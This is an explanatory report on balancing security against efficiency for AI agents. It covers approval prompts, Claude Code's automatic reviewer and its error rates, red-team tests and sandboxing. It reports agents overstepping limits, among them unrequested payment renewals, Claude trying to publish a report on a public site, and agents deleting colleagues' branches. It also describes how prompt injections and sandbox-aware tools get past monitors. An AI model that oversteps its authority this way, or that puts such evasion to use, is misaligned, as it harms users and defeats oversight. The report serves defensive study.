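# Security versus efficiency in the operational use of AI, and how an industry could decide what risk is acceptable

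## What security and efficiency mean when an AI agent does the work

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act as well as write text. The tools might be a web browser, a company mailbox, a database or a payment system. Each action the agent requests through a tool, such as reading a file or sending a message, is a tool call. A person gives the agent a goal. The agent splits the goal into steps, makes a tool call, reads the result and picks the next step, repeating this until it finishes or meets a stopping condition. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also includes in its definition that people check the system much less often than it acts.

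That condition accounts for most of the savings and much of the danger. An agent that waited for a person at every step would save little labour. But when nobody watches each step, an agent can make a mistaken payment or delete the wrong file before anyone notices, whereas the reader of a chatbot's false answer can usually check and correct it. So an organisation that uses agents has to decide what they may access, who checks their actions, and how much delay, cost and lost work the checks are worth.

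*Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, attributes both the risk and the productivity of agents to their privilege, meaning the access they hold to act on someone's behalf. Blocking an agent's access to the payment system prevents it from paying the wrong supplier, but also from paying the right one. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) summarises more than 80 comments that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) received on the subject in March 2026. It highlights Boston Consulting Group's view that the security question moves from what a model can generate to what a system may execute.

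### The invoice agent

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses invoice processing as a simple example that illustrates most of the concepts. An employee compares each invoice with the purchase order and the vendor record, notices anything odd, and either submits the invoice or asks someone about it. Conventional software makes the comparison by fixed rules and stops when an input falls outside them. An agent can read the related correspondence, choose among its tools and continue when some information is missing, which is why a company with messy invoices would want one.

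Suppose the agent finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse, which would hold up the invoices. The employee would recognise renewal as a new commitment and escalate it. The software would stop because no rule covers the case. The agent may infer that renewal supports its task and try to pay. Every component might allow the payment because the vendor is approved and the amount is under the limit, even though nobody authorised the contract. OpenAI's test is whether renewal is part of the task the agent was given, and access to the payment system does not make it so. According to Wallsten and Lam, Docusign described a similar case to NIST, in which a $1 million renewal goes through without a checkpoint.

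The example is hypothetical, and it makes the employee look a little too careful, since people also renew software without asking. But it shows a kind of failure that requires neither an attacker nor a broken component.

### Security, and the harm that nobody can undo

Security here concerns the probability and size of harm from attack, error or overreach. An attack on the invoice agent could be a line of hidden text in a supplier's PDF that tells it to change the supplier's bank details. This is a prompt injection, which hides instructions in content an agent reads to make it act for someone other than its user. An error would be reading $1,450 as $14,500. The renewal is an example of overreach. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji and Wu, 2026) defines privilege escalation as agent actions that exceed the least privilege the user's task requires, which covers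 both the renewal and the hijacked payment. Unit 42 suspects that attackers may not be the largest source of trouble. Agents do not behave the same way every time, so trusted users will sometimes cause harm through them by accident.

A company needs to count irreversible harm separately from losses it can recover. It can ask for its money back if the agent pays an invoice twice, but it can't recall a file of suppliers' bank details that the agent has sent to a stranger. For an AI developer, the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, is also irreversible, because whoever copies them has the model. A company can weigh many small recoverable losses against the labour it saves each month, but later savings can't make leaked information secret again. Part of the harm from leaked bank details also falls on the suppliers, who had no say in how the company set up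 its agent. Economists call this kind of harm an externality.

Syed and colleagues define four risk tiers that take reversibility into account. Their top tier, for irreversible harm, covers healthcare, critical infrastructure and legal systems. They rate the management of financial accounts one tier lower, as significant but recoverable. Sorting by field is imprecise, because the invoice agent belongs to the financial tier but can still leak bank details or bind the company to a contract. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends the finer approach of classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

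### Efficiency, in five parts

An organisation can control an agent in several ways. An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one tool call before it runs. An automatic reviewer is a model that makes the same decision in the person's place. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, systems and networks the agent can reach. An egress allow-list names the only outside addresses to which a system may send data. Model providers also add misuse filters, which are classifiers that block requests or answers they classify as dangerous. Each of these controls has drawbacks, which fall into five categories.

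The most visible loss of efficiency from security controls is waiting time. If the invoice agent makes 200 tool calls a day that need approval, and a person takes three minutes on average to answer each one, the agent is idle for ten hours a day. People who approve calls all day tend to stop reading what they approve. Controls also block some legitimate work. Syed and colleagues note that the usefulness of detectors for prompt injection depends on how much is lost when they block harmless tasks, which varies from one workplace to another.

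The labour of setting up and maintaining controls is easier to overlook. Someone has to write the rules and review them when a read-only tool gains write access. Unit 42 advises companies to revisit their policies every eight weeks. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that a phone app has a developer who can set its access policy, while an agent often has only a user who types a task in plain language and may know nothing about security.

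Computing costs rise when a second model checks the first, or when the company stores records of everything the agent did. The increase can be small. Ji and Wu report minimal overhead for their own design, which tracks how information flows between an agent and its tools and enforces rules on that flow, though they ran the tests themselves.

The last part, tasks never attempted, does not appear in any log. A company that keeps agents out of its payment system records no wrong payments by agents, but its clerks still do the work by hand. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among the people and firms who answered NIST that security concerns are a barrier to adoption. The loss is therefore probably real, but its size is unknown. Official advice adds to it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners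 say organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, read strictly, rules out the invoice agent once it can make payments. The agencies openly accept this loss and want resilience, reversibility and containment to come ahead of efficiency gains until standards mature.

Controls that slow work down can also weaken security. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult may push users toward less governed alternatives. Tools that employees use without their organisation's approval or knowledge are usually called shadow AI. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) covers a survey by the security vendor Delinea in which 76% of employees said they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. That figure may overstate the problem, since Delinea sells security products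 and "at some point" will include trivial cases. Even if the share were much smaller, a company would still have to judge a control by its effect on the employees who bypass it as well as those who follow it.

### Putting numbers on it

Suppose the invoice agent requests 1,000 payments in a month, of which 10 are harmful. An automatic reviewer gives each payment a danger score and blocks those above a threshold. Blocking a harmless payment is a false positive, and letting a harmful one through is a false negative. The figures below are invented.

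| Set-up | Harmful payments let through (of 10) | Harmless payments blocked (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 4 | 10 |
| Strict threshold | 1 | 100 |
| Strictest threshold | 0 | 400 |
| Loose threshold, and the payment system refuses any payment without a purchase order | 1 | 10 |

At the strict threshold, the reviewer blocks 109 payments, of which only 9 are harmful. About eleven in twelve alarms are false, even though the reviewer catches nine-tenths of the harmful payments and passes nine-tenths of the harmless ones. Any control that looks for rare events has this problem, so a reviewer with respectable error rates can still exhaust the people who handle its alarms.

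Blast radius is the harm an agent could still do after all enforced controls have worked. Say the company's account holds $2 million. The bank refuses any payment above $5,000 and any payment after the twentieth in a day, and an accountant reads the list every evening and can freeze the account. A hijacked agent could then send out $100,000 before the accountant looks. (OpenAI uses "reachable surface" for everything the agent can get at before such limits apply, which here includes the whole $2 million.)

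Blast radius does not account for likelihood. If the company puts the chance of one such day at 2% a year, its expected loss is $2,000 a year. This is part of its residual risk, the risk that remains once the chosen controls are in place. Risk tolerance is the amount of residual risk the company has decided to accept, however it decides. It might accept $5,000 a year in expected losses and no single loss above $50,000. The invoice agent's expected loss would then be acceptable, but the loss from one such day would be too large. Lowering the payment limit to $2,500 would bring both within the company's tolerance.

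### Moving along the curve and shifting it

The three thresholds in the table are points on a single curve that plots the share of harmless work completed against the share of harm prevented. Going from loose to strict stops three more harmful payments but blocks 90 more invoices, or 30 for each payment stopped. Stopping the last harmful payment blocks another 300. The curve bends because the easy cases are caught first, and those that remain look more and more like ordinary business.

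*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) presents a real system with a dial of this kind. The system decides which tools an agent can see for a task, and the dial is a penalty on risk, written λ. Varying λ traces out a Pareto frontier, the line of settings on which improving either safety or the task success rate makes the other worse.

In the bottom row of the table, the reviewer keeps its loose threshold, but three of the four harmful payments it misses fail anyway because the payment system no longer accepts payments without a purchase order. The company gets the safety of the strict threshold without blocking any more honest invoices than it did under the loose one. Doing the same work with less access shifts the whole curve. Unit 42 gives a simpler example. An agent that prepares for meetings by going through someone's email needs a tool for reading email but not one for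 writing it. Without the writing tool, a successful prompt injection can no longer send anything by email, and the meeting notes are as good as before.

A shift takes labour, because someone has to work out what each task needs, and it is only possible when the work is predictable enough for anyone to know. If 50 legitimate invoices a month arrived without a purchase order, the new rule would block those too, and part of the apparent shift would really be a move along the curve. Syed and colleagues make the general point that hard limits on an agent's actions give strong guarantees but reduce flexibility.

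Designs that adapt to the task try to keep that loss small. *ATrust* (2026) describes a defence that gradually admits outside information as the task requires, whereas rival defences keep a fixed boundary. Some rivals let fewer attacks succeed but often lost a substantial amount of useful work. ATrust had the best combined score in seven of ten pairings of benchmark and model. Its developers ran those tests, and any measured curve holds only for the attacks tested. Filings that Wallsten and Lam summarise cite cases in which attackers who adapted to a defence got past it more than 90% of the time.

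### Why older access rules fit agents badly

Companies have long had rules about who may access what. In the usual arrangement, as TechRadar's *How AI agents are wrecking havoc in legacy security setups* describes it, a user belongs to a group, the group holds a permission, and someone reviews the permission once a year. That is tolerable at human speed, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Agentic AI Demands a New Approach to Identity and Access Management* puts an agent's pace at thousands of actions an hour. An agent taking 1,000 actions an hour, day and night, would take almost nine million between annual reviews, while an employee taking 100 each working day would take about 25,000. Both articles are trade-press opinion and real rates will vary enormously, but an agent working at a hundredth of that pace would still take over three times as many actions as the employee.

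The older rules also depend on human judgement, mostly implicitly. Good sense did much to keep employees within what their jobs required, even when their logins allowed more. Nearly all employees hold more access than they use, according to SC Media's *Why teams must take a least-privileged access approach in the AI era*, and an agent with the same standing permissions can keep trying them without pause. In the Delinea survey, IT leaders reported using a person's existing permissions to limit the agent's access, and those may include privileges the person has built up over years. Some 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Bongu, in *AI Agents Don't Break IAM, They Break Its Assumptions*, argues that traditional systems base permissions on who someone is, while an agent's permissions should depend on the specific task, the sensitivity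 of the data and the risk. In practice, however, an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether the task needs them or not, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe what can follow in a scenario close to the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and checks the permissions only when it deploys the agent. Later, an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's access, and so can change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. Meanwhile, many organisations are giving up the human check before they have a full record to replace it. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*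 (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% let agents act without human sign-off and 49% can audit every action an agent takes.

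## Approval of an agent's actions by people and by automatic reviewers

The simplest check on an agent is to require a person's approval before it acts. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask a person to approve individual actions while the agent works. Much of the public evidence on how well this works comes from Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic has since made an automatic reviewer the default in place of most approval prompts.

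### What happens at an approval prompt

In manual mode, Claude Code can read the files in the folder where the user started it. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), it needs permission to edit a file, read outside that folder or run a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the operating system. Suppose a developer asks it to delete the files left from the last build and recompile the program. The agent chooses a tool call, in this case the shell command `make clean && make`. Before the command runs, the software around the model compares the call with the user's saved permission rules. If no rule decides whether the command is allowed, the agent stops and the command appears on the screen. The developer can allow it once, allow it and ask not to see such prompts again, or refuse it. After a refusal, the agent has to find another way or ask what the developer wants.

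*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this same command, `make clean`, to show how little a prompt may reveal. The command carries out whatever the project's Makefile, a file of build instructions, lists under "clean". In one of the paper's two example projects it deletes the build folder, and in the other it deletes the source code and its entire history. The developer sees the same line in both cases and would have to open the Makefile to tell them apart, which takes much longer than a click. A prompt from the invoice agent would have the same weakness. It could show the supplier's name, the amount and an account number, but the accountant would have to ring the supplier to learn whether the account number was genuine.

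### How people answer

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness. If 998 of every 1,000 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them, and Anthropic accepts that most approval prompts concern safe, routine commands. Stronger evidence of carelessness is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, where a plan is an outline of the work it intends to do. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because people often reject a plan for reasons of taste unrelated to danger, but they still have to read the plan to reject it for those reasons.

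Users also switch off or reduce the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so a rule that allows every Python command allows nearly everything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

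People who see too many approval prompts stop paying attention to them, a problem usually called approval fatigue. Wang and colleagues compare these prompts to browser security warnings, which earlier research found people click through more than 90% of the time. They note that one request to reorganise a login module can trigger dozens of prompts in Claude Code. Clicking "always allow" relieves the fatigue, but it expands what the agent may do, and the permission is not narrowed later. A sandbox can also reduce prompts, though Anthropic describes it as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

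### The study of 1,053 testers

Approval rates cannot show how often people catch a dangerous command, because nobody knows how many dangerous commands they saw. Anthropic therefore paid a research vendor to run an experiment. The vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study and gave them a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

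The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 and that 110 got past both. Requiring approval from both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, so adding a tired person behind a good classifier catches very little more. The testers also did worse than usual on the commands that the reviewer missed, stopping only 6 of 116, or about 5%.

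There are reasons to discount the result. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the answer. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. An engineer with access to her own company's customer database would presumably look harder, though knowing that someone was watching should have made the testers more careful. The published account also gives no figure for harmless commands blocked in the experiment, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. But these flaws are unlikely to explain the whole gap of 75 percentage points. The study is good evidence that habitual clicking catches few dangerous commands, even obvious ones, but much weaker evidence about an engineer who gets three prompts a day and reads them.

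### How the automatic reviewer decides

Anthropic calls the mode with the automatic reviewer "auto mode". It became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps the following week.

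According to Anthropic, auto mode applies fixed rules before the automatic check. A call that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching the code, skips the check, as does a call that matches a narrow rule the user has saved, such as permission to run a code formatter. Auto mode sets aside broad rules, such as permission to run every Python command, because they would let the riskiest calls skip the check. Edits to files inside the project folder also go through unchecked, which Anthropic justifies on the grounds that developers can review them later through version control, the software that keeps each file's history.

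Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, goes to a classifier. The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic wrote the engineering post, and it works in two stages. The first stage is a fast filter that gives a yes or no answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The call runs unless the filter flags it, in which case the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it gives a verdict. Most calls pass the filter, so the slower, more expensive second stage runs on only a few.

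The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules on what to block, such as destroying data, switching off logging, using credentials the agent came across, or pushing changes without the required review. They then list narrow exceptions, such as installing software packages that the project already lists, and explain how to judge what the user authorised. Consent is interpreted strictly, so a request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of the code) does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. Unlike a misuse filter, this classifier checks whether the agent has stayed within an ordinary request.

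The classifier makes that judgement from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls alone. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results of earlier calls because they can contain prompt injections. A separate detector scans the results and adds a warning for the agent when a passage looks like an injection. With this limited information, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up or guessed the number of a job it is trying to cancel.

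When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no person is present. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

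The system is meant to stop actions like one Claude attempted inside Anthropic. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer did not approve this and asked the user what to do.

### Two sets of error rates

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. It measured false negatives on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, as the invoice agent did with its unrequested renewal. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports far worse results from an independent stress test of the same product in April 2026.

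| Test | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fast filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Anthropic, both stages | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, all 253 actions | 81.0% (115 of 142) | 19.8% (22 of 111) |
| Ji and colleagues, the 160 actions the classifier checked | 70.3% (64 of 91) | 31.9% (22 of 69) |

The first two rows show that the slower stage removes about nineteen in twenty of the wrong blocks but also releases some harmful actions that the filter had caught. The false negative rate of 17% is imprecise because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but had treated something the user said as consent to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request,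 or proposed change to shared code) has not asked it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it tried did more harm than good.

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests that a system administrator might make, to delete old branches, cancel stale jobs, restart unhealthy services or clear out stored files. They varied how precisely each request named its target, how many items it could cover, and whether the items were in a test system or in live use. Each simulated environment held some items the user had authorised the agent to touch and very similar ones it had to leave alone, perhaps because they belonged to a colleague. A language model then checked every action that changed something and labelled it as inside or outside the authorised set. A person relabelled 50 of the actions and agreed with the model on 44.

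The choice of cases explains much of the gap. Anthropic's 10,000 calls were a cross-section of everyday coding, and most were easy to approve, while every harmless action in the stress test changed something and was similar to actions that were forbidden. Anthropic's 52 harmful cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may well be harder to spot. Ji and colleagues say the two false negative rates are not directly comparable.

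File edits explain another part, because the classifier never receives edits made inside the project folder. These made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were harmful. The simulated environments kept their lists of jobs and stored files in ordinary project files, so an agent that couldn't find the usual command edited the list instead. Deleting something from a real cloud storage service doesn't normally work that way, so the test probably overstates this gap for everyday programming. But some teams run their infrastructure from configuration files in the project folder, and for them an unchecked edit can change a live system.

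Neither explanation covers the 70.3% of harmful actions that the classifier checked and let through. On the branch-deletion tasks, the agent used only shell commands, so every action reached the classifier, which let through 17 of the 22 harmful ones. Anthropic's engineering post gives deleting old branches on a vague request as an example of what auto mode would block. Twenty-two actions is a small sample, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the state of a project. Even so, the pattern fits Anthropic's account of the classifier's misses. The classifier recognises dangerous kinds of command fairly well but is less reliable at identifying whose branch a command would delete.

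The stress test also compared live systems with test systems, where the stakes are lower. The classifier blocked 34.8% of harmless actions on live systems, compared with 9.2% on test systems. It still missed 74.7% of harmful actions on live systems, compared with 88.1% on test systems. Across all the tasks, which were vague administrative requests, the share that the agent completed safely rose only from 29.7% with no checks to 32.8% in auto mode.

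### Judging a command by its effects

A classifier that reads `make clean && make`, like a developer asked to approve it, can't tell from the text alone what the command will do. Wu and colleagues propose a system, Caper, that takes a snapshot of the sandbox, runs the command inside it and holds back the output. A separate model then receives a short report of which files changed, which secrets the command read and which outside addresses it tried to reach. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the model refused.

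One test used 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command calls a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with auto mode and in 6.9% when Caper replaced auto mode's classifier, with the same agent and reviewing model. On 682 more varied tasks, the rate fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The agent was not Claude and the reviewing model came from OpenAI, so the results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic sells.

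Each of the 102 tasks had a harmless twin with an identical request and command. A reviewer that read the whole dialogue but had no report of effects blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of them and also let less harm through, so better evidence improved the trade-off between false positives and missed harm. The median decision took 3.2 seconds with the report, plus about half a second for the sandbox, compared with 3.3 seconds without it. The cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

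Wu and colleagues tested their own system, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who knew how the system worked. Such an attacker could build a tool that does no harm until it detects that it has left the sandbox. The method also works only for effects that Caper can undo. Caper has to cut off the network during the trial run because restoring a snapshot cannot undo a password leak.

### Outside tests and real sessions

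Anthropic hired two outside firms to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that succeeded, and Apollo then tested it again on a hidden set that Anthropic had never received. Anthropic reports that the new version caught about half of the hidden attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the hidden set are the ones that matter, because the combined figure includes attacks Anthropic had already studied.

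Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode, which uses an automatic reviewer, but only 0.09% succeeded on average against the same models without a reviewer. Nearly all the resistance therefore came from the models, and the test could hardly have shown a benefit from the reviewer. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the model had full access and 5.83% succeeded with Codex's automatic reviewer on, a drop of about two-thirds. OpenAI updated that reviewer soon afterwards, and the tests used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs that lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own connections.

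Willison (2026), who writes a widely read blog on software, responded that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. Later that August, a security researcher found a way to defeat the reviewer, and Willison agreed with the researcher's conclusion that unattended agents at risk of attack should run in a sandbox.

Evidence from real use would be more useful than any of these tests, and Anthropic offers some. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4%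 of those in auto mode.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so the comparison depends on how often each kind of session is flagged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety systems flag 2% of manual sessions and 6% of auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 0.126% of all manual sessions and 0.144% of all auto mode sessions, making the rate higher in auto mode. Users also weren't assigned to a mode at random. If engineers switch to manual approval when they touch live systems, as some of Anthropic's customers say they do, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm however well people review them. The figures are consistent with auto mode being safer, but they don't establish it on their own.

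The same difficulty affects the main evidence on efficiency. Anthropic says that auto mode users in its team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Those users chose to switch, and they may already have been writing more code or have had work that suits an agent. A count of pull requests also doesn't show whether anyone needed them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a companion piece of customer interviews, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. That increase is easier to credit to auto mode, because auto mode removes interruptions.

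Vorwerck also reports that the reviewer blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto, and presents this as a sign that the reviewer is useful. It might be, but wrong blocks alone could produce the same figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one wrong block even if the agent does nothing harmful.

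### A day of 1,000 actions

The following example compares these rates using invented volumes. A company's agents request 1,000 actions a day, of which 2 are harmful. A person takes 10 seconds to check an action. In the rows for the automatic reviewer, a person also spends 10 seconds on each action the reviewer blocks.

| Method | Person's time per day | Harmful actions caught (of 2) | Harmless actions blocked (of 998) |
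|---|---|---|---|
| No check | none | 0 | 0 |
| Person checks every action, at the testers' average of 13.6% | 2 h 47 min | 0.27 | up to 30 |
| Person checks every action, at the rate of 5% after 50 prompts | 2 h 47 min | 0.10 | up to 30 |
| Automatic reviewer, at Anthropic's published rates | about 1 min | 1.66 | 4 |
| Automatic reviewer, at the stress-test rates | 33 min | 0.38 | 198 |

The figure of 30 comes from the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users refuse. Some of those refusals will be changes of mind rather than mistakes, so 30 is an upper limit.

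For someone who checks 1,000 actions a day, the third row is more realistic than the second, because 950 of the checks come after the fiftieth prompt. At the rate in the third row, the company spends almost 28 hours on checks for each harmful action it stops. Even at the testers' average, it spends about 10 hours. Ten seconds per check also understates the delay from manual approval, because it leaves out the time an agent sits idle until somebody looks at the screen. An automatic check that took three seconds would hold up the agents for 50 minutes in total, without occupying anyone.

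At Anthropic's rates, the reviewer catches five harmful actions in six and wrongly blocks four harmless ones a day, most of which require only one retry by the agent. It still lets through 0.34 harmful actions a day, or about 85 in a year of 250 working days. Whether the company can accept those 85 depends almost entirely on what they are; overwritten scratch files, for example, would not matter.

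The last row is a pessimistic bound, since it treats every action of the day as a vague administrative request. If one action in five were wrongly blocked, a session would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about a hundred actions, and the agents would go back to asking a person before the day ended. A company whose agents do mostly this kind of work should expect results between the last two rows, and would benefit from measuring its own rates before relying on either.

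### Where a person's approval still earns its cost

Wang and colleagues argue that no model can take over these decisions completely. Users' requests are imprecise, and sometimes only the user knows what would settle an unclear case. A model that judges another model is also open to the same kinds of manipulation. They also cite their survey, in which no product relied on a model to infer whether an action matched the user's intention. That evidence soon became outdated, since auto mode makes much the same inference and is now a default. The argument about missing information has held up better, because most of the errors Anthropic's reviewer makes are about whether the user consented, which a person can easily confirm.

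It makes sense to ask for people's approval where their intentions matter most and the questions are few, and plans are the clearest case. One plan can cover work that would otherwise produce dozens of prompts, and it describes that work in terms the user cares about. Users reject 39% of plans, which shows that they engage with them. If the agent has misunderstood the task, the user finds out before it has done anything. But approving a plan does not protect against a prompt injection that the agent reads an hour later, so individual actions still need some kind of check.

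Rare actions that nobody can undo may still need careful human review. Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace such review on high-stakes infrastructure, and that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully. The customers in Vorwerck's interviews, whom Anthropic presumably picked because they were satisfied, set similar limits. An engineer at Gusto checks each call by hand when a session touches production systems. A manager at Garner Health, a health technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code.

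Ji and colleagues suggest a related change: the reviewer could ask for confirmation of risky actions on live systems instead of refusing them. Wrongly flagging an action would then delay the user by only a few seconds. The reviewer would still have to detect the risk first, so a company may prefer a fixed rule that sends certain kinds of action to a person regardless of the reviewer's output.

Suppose 10 of the invented company's 1,000 daily actions are irreversible, and one of the two harmful actions is among them. The automatic reviewer would miss that one 17% of the time, or about once in six days. If an engineer spends two minutes on each of the ten and catches half of what the reviewer missed, the company prevents one irreversible harm about every twelve days, for roughly four hours of reading. That time is well spent if the harm is a deleted customer database, but not if it is a badly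 worded email. The engineer's review also works only if the list stays short. If the rule sent the same engineer a hundred actions a day, half of them would arrive after the fiftieth prompt, when the testers were catching only about one in twenty harmful actions.

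## Sandboxes, network limits and narrow credentials

A reviewer that catches five in six harmful actions still lets one in six run. Confinement limits the damage without having to judge the action, because the operating system, the network or the payment system blocks anything outside fixed limits, whoever approved it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains why even a well-defended model needs such limits. On one prompt injection benchmark, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time, but attackers who can adapt over 100 attempts succeed about 5–6% of the time.

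### File isolation

When a coding agent runs `make clean` inside a sandbox, a person or classifier reviewing the command sees only those two words, but the operating system checks every attempt to write or delete a file, including attempts by programs that `make` starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the check has to happen at this level because software that inspects tool calls can no longer monitor a command once it starts another program, and attackers often exploit this by calling a restricted tool through a permitted one.

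The operating system blocks the Makefile from deleting the developer's photographs, but not the source code in the project folder, because the agent has to be able to write there. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can open a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deletion. That would protect the source code from `make clean`, though presumably not from an agent that overwrites a file with nonsense.

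Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes outside the project folder but allows reads, so an agent may be able to read passwords saved elsewhere on the computer. NVIDIA recommends blocking those reads too, but treats only the limits on writing and network access as mandatory.

Some files inside the project folder also need protection. An agent's settings can name commands that run automatically, often outside the sandbox, so an agent that edits its own settings may be able to escape. NVIDIA recommends letting only the user edit these files, by hand, with no option to approve an agent's edits. Anthropic received reports of a related flaw in Claude Code, where a settings file in a downloaded project could trigger a command before the user was asked whether they trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading such settings.

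Lighter sandboxes share the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape. A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own kernel, gives stronger isolation. NVIDIA says the extra computing time is often modest compared with the time the model takes. Anthropic had other problems with the virtual machine in its Cowork product. When the whole agent ran inside it, any failure at start-up made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent out and used the virtual machine only for code the agent executes. Customers' security teams also found that their software could not monitor activity inside the machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

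### The network allow-list

A program in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay that runs outside the sandbox and compares each destination with the egress allow-list. If the address is not on the list, the user has to decide whether to allow the connection. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that file and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any keys it can read, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

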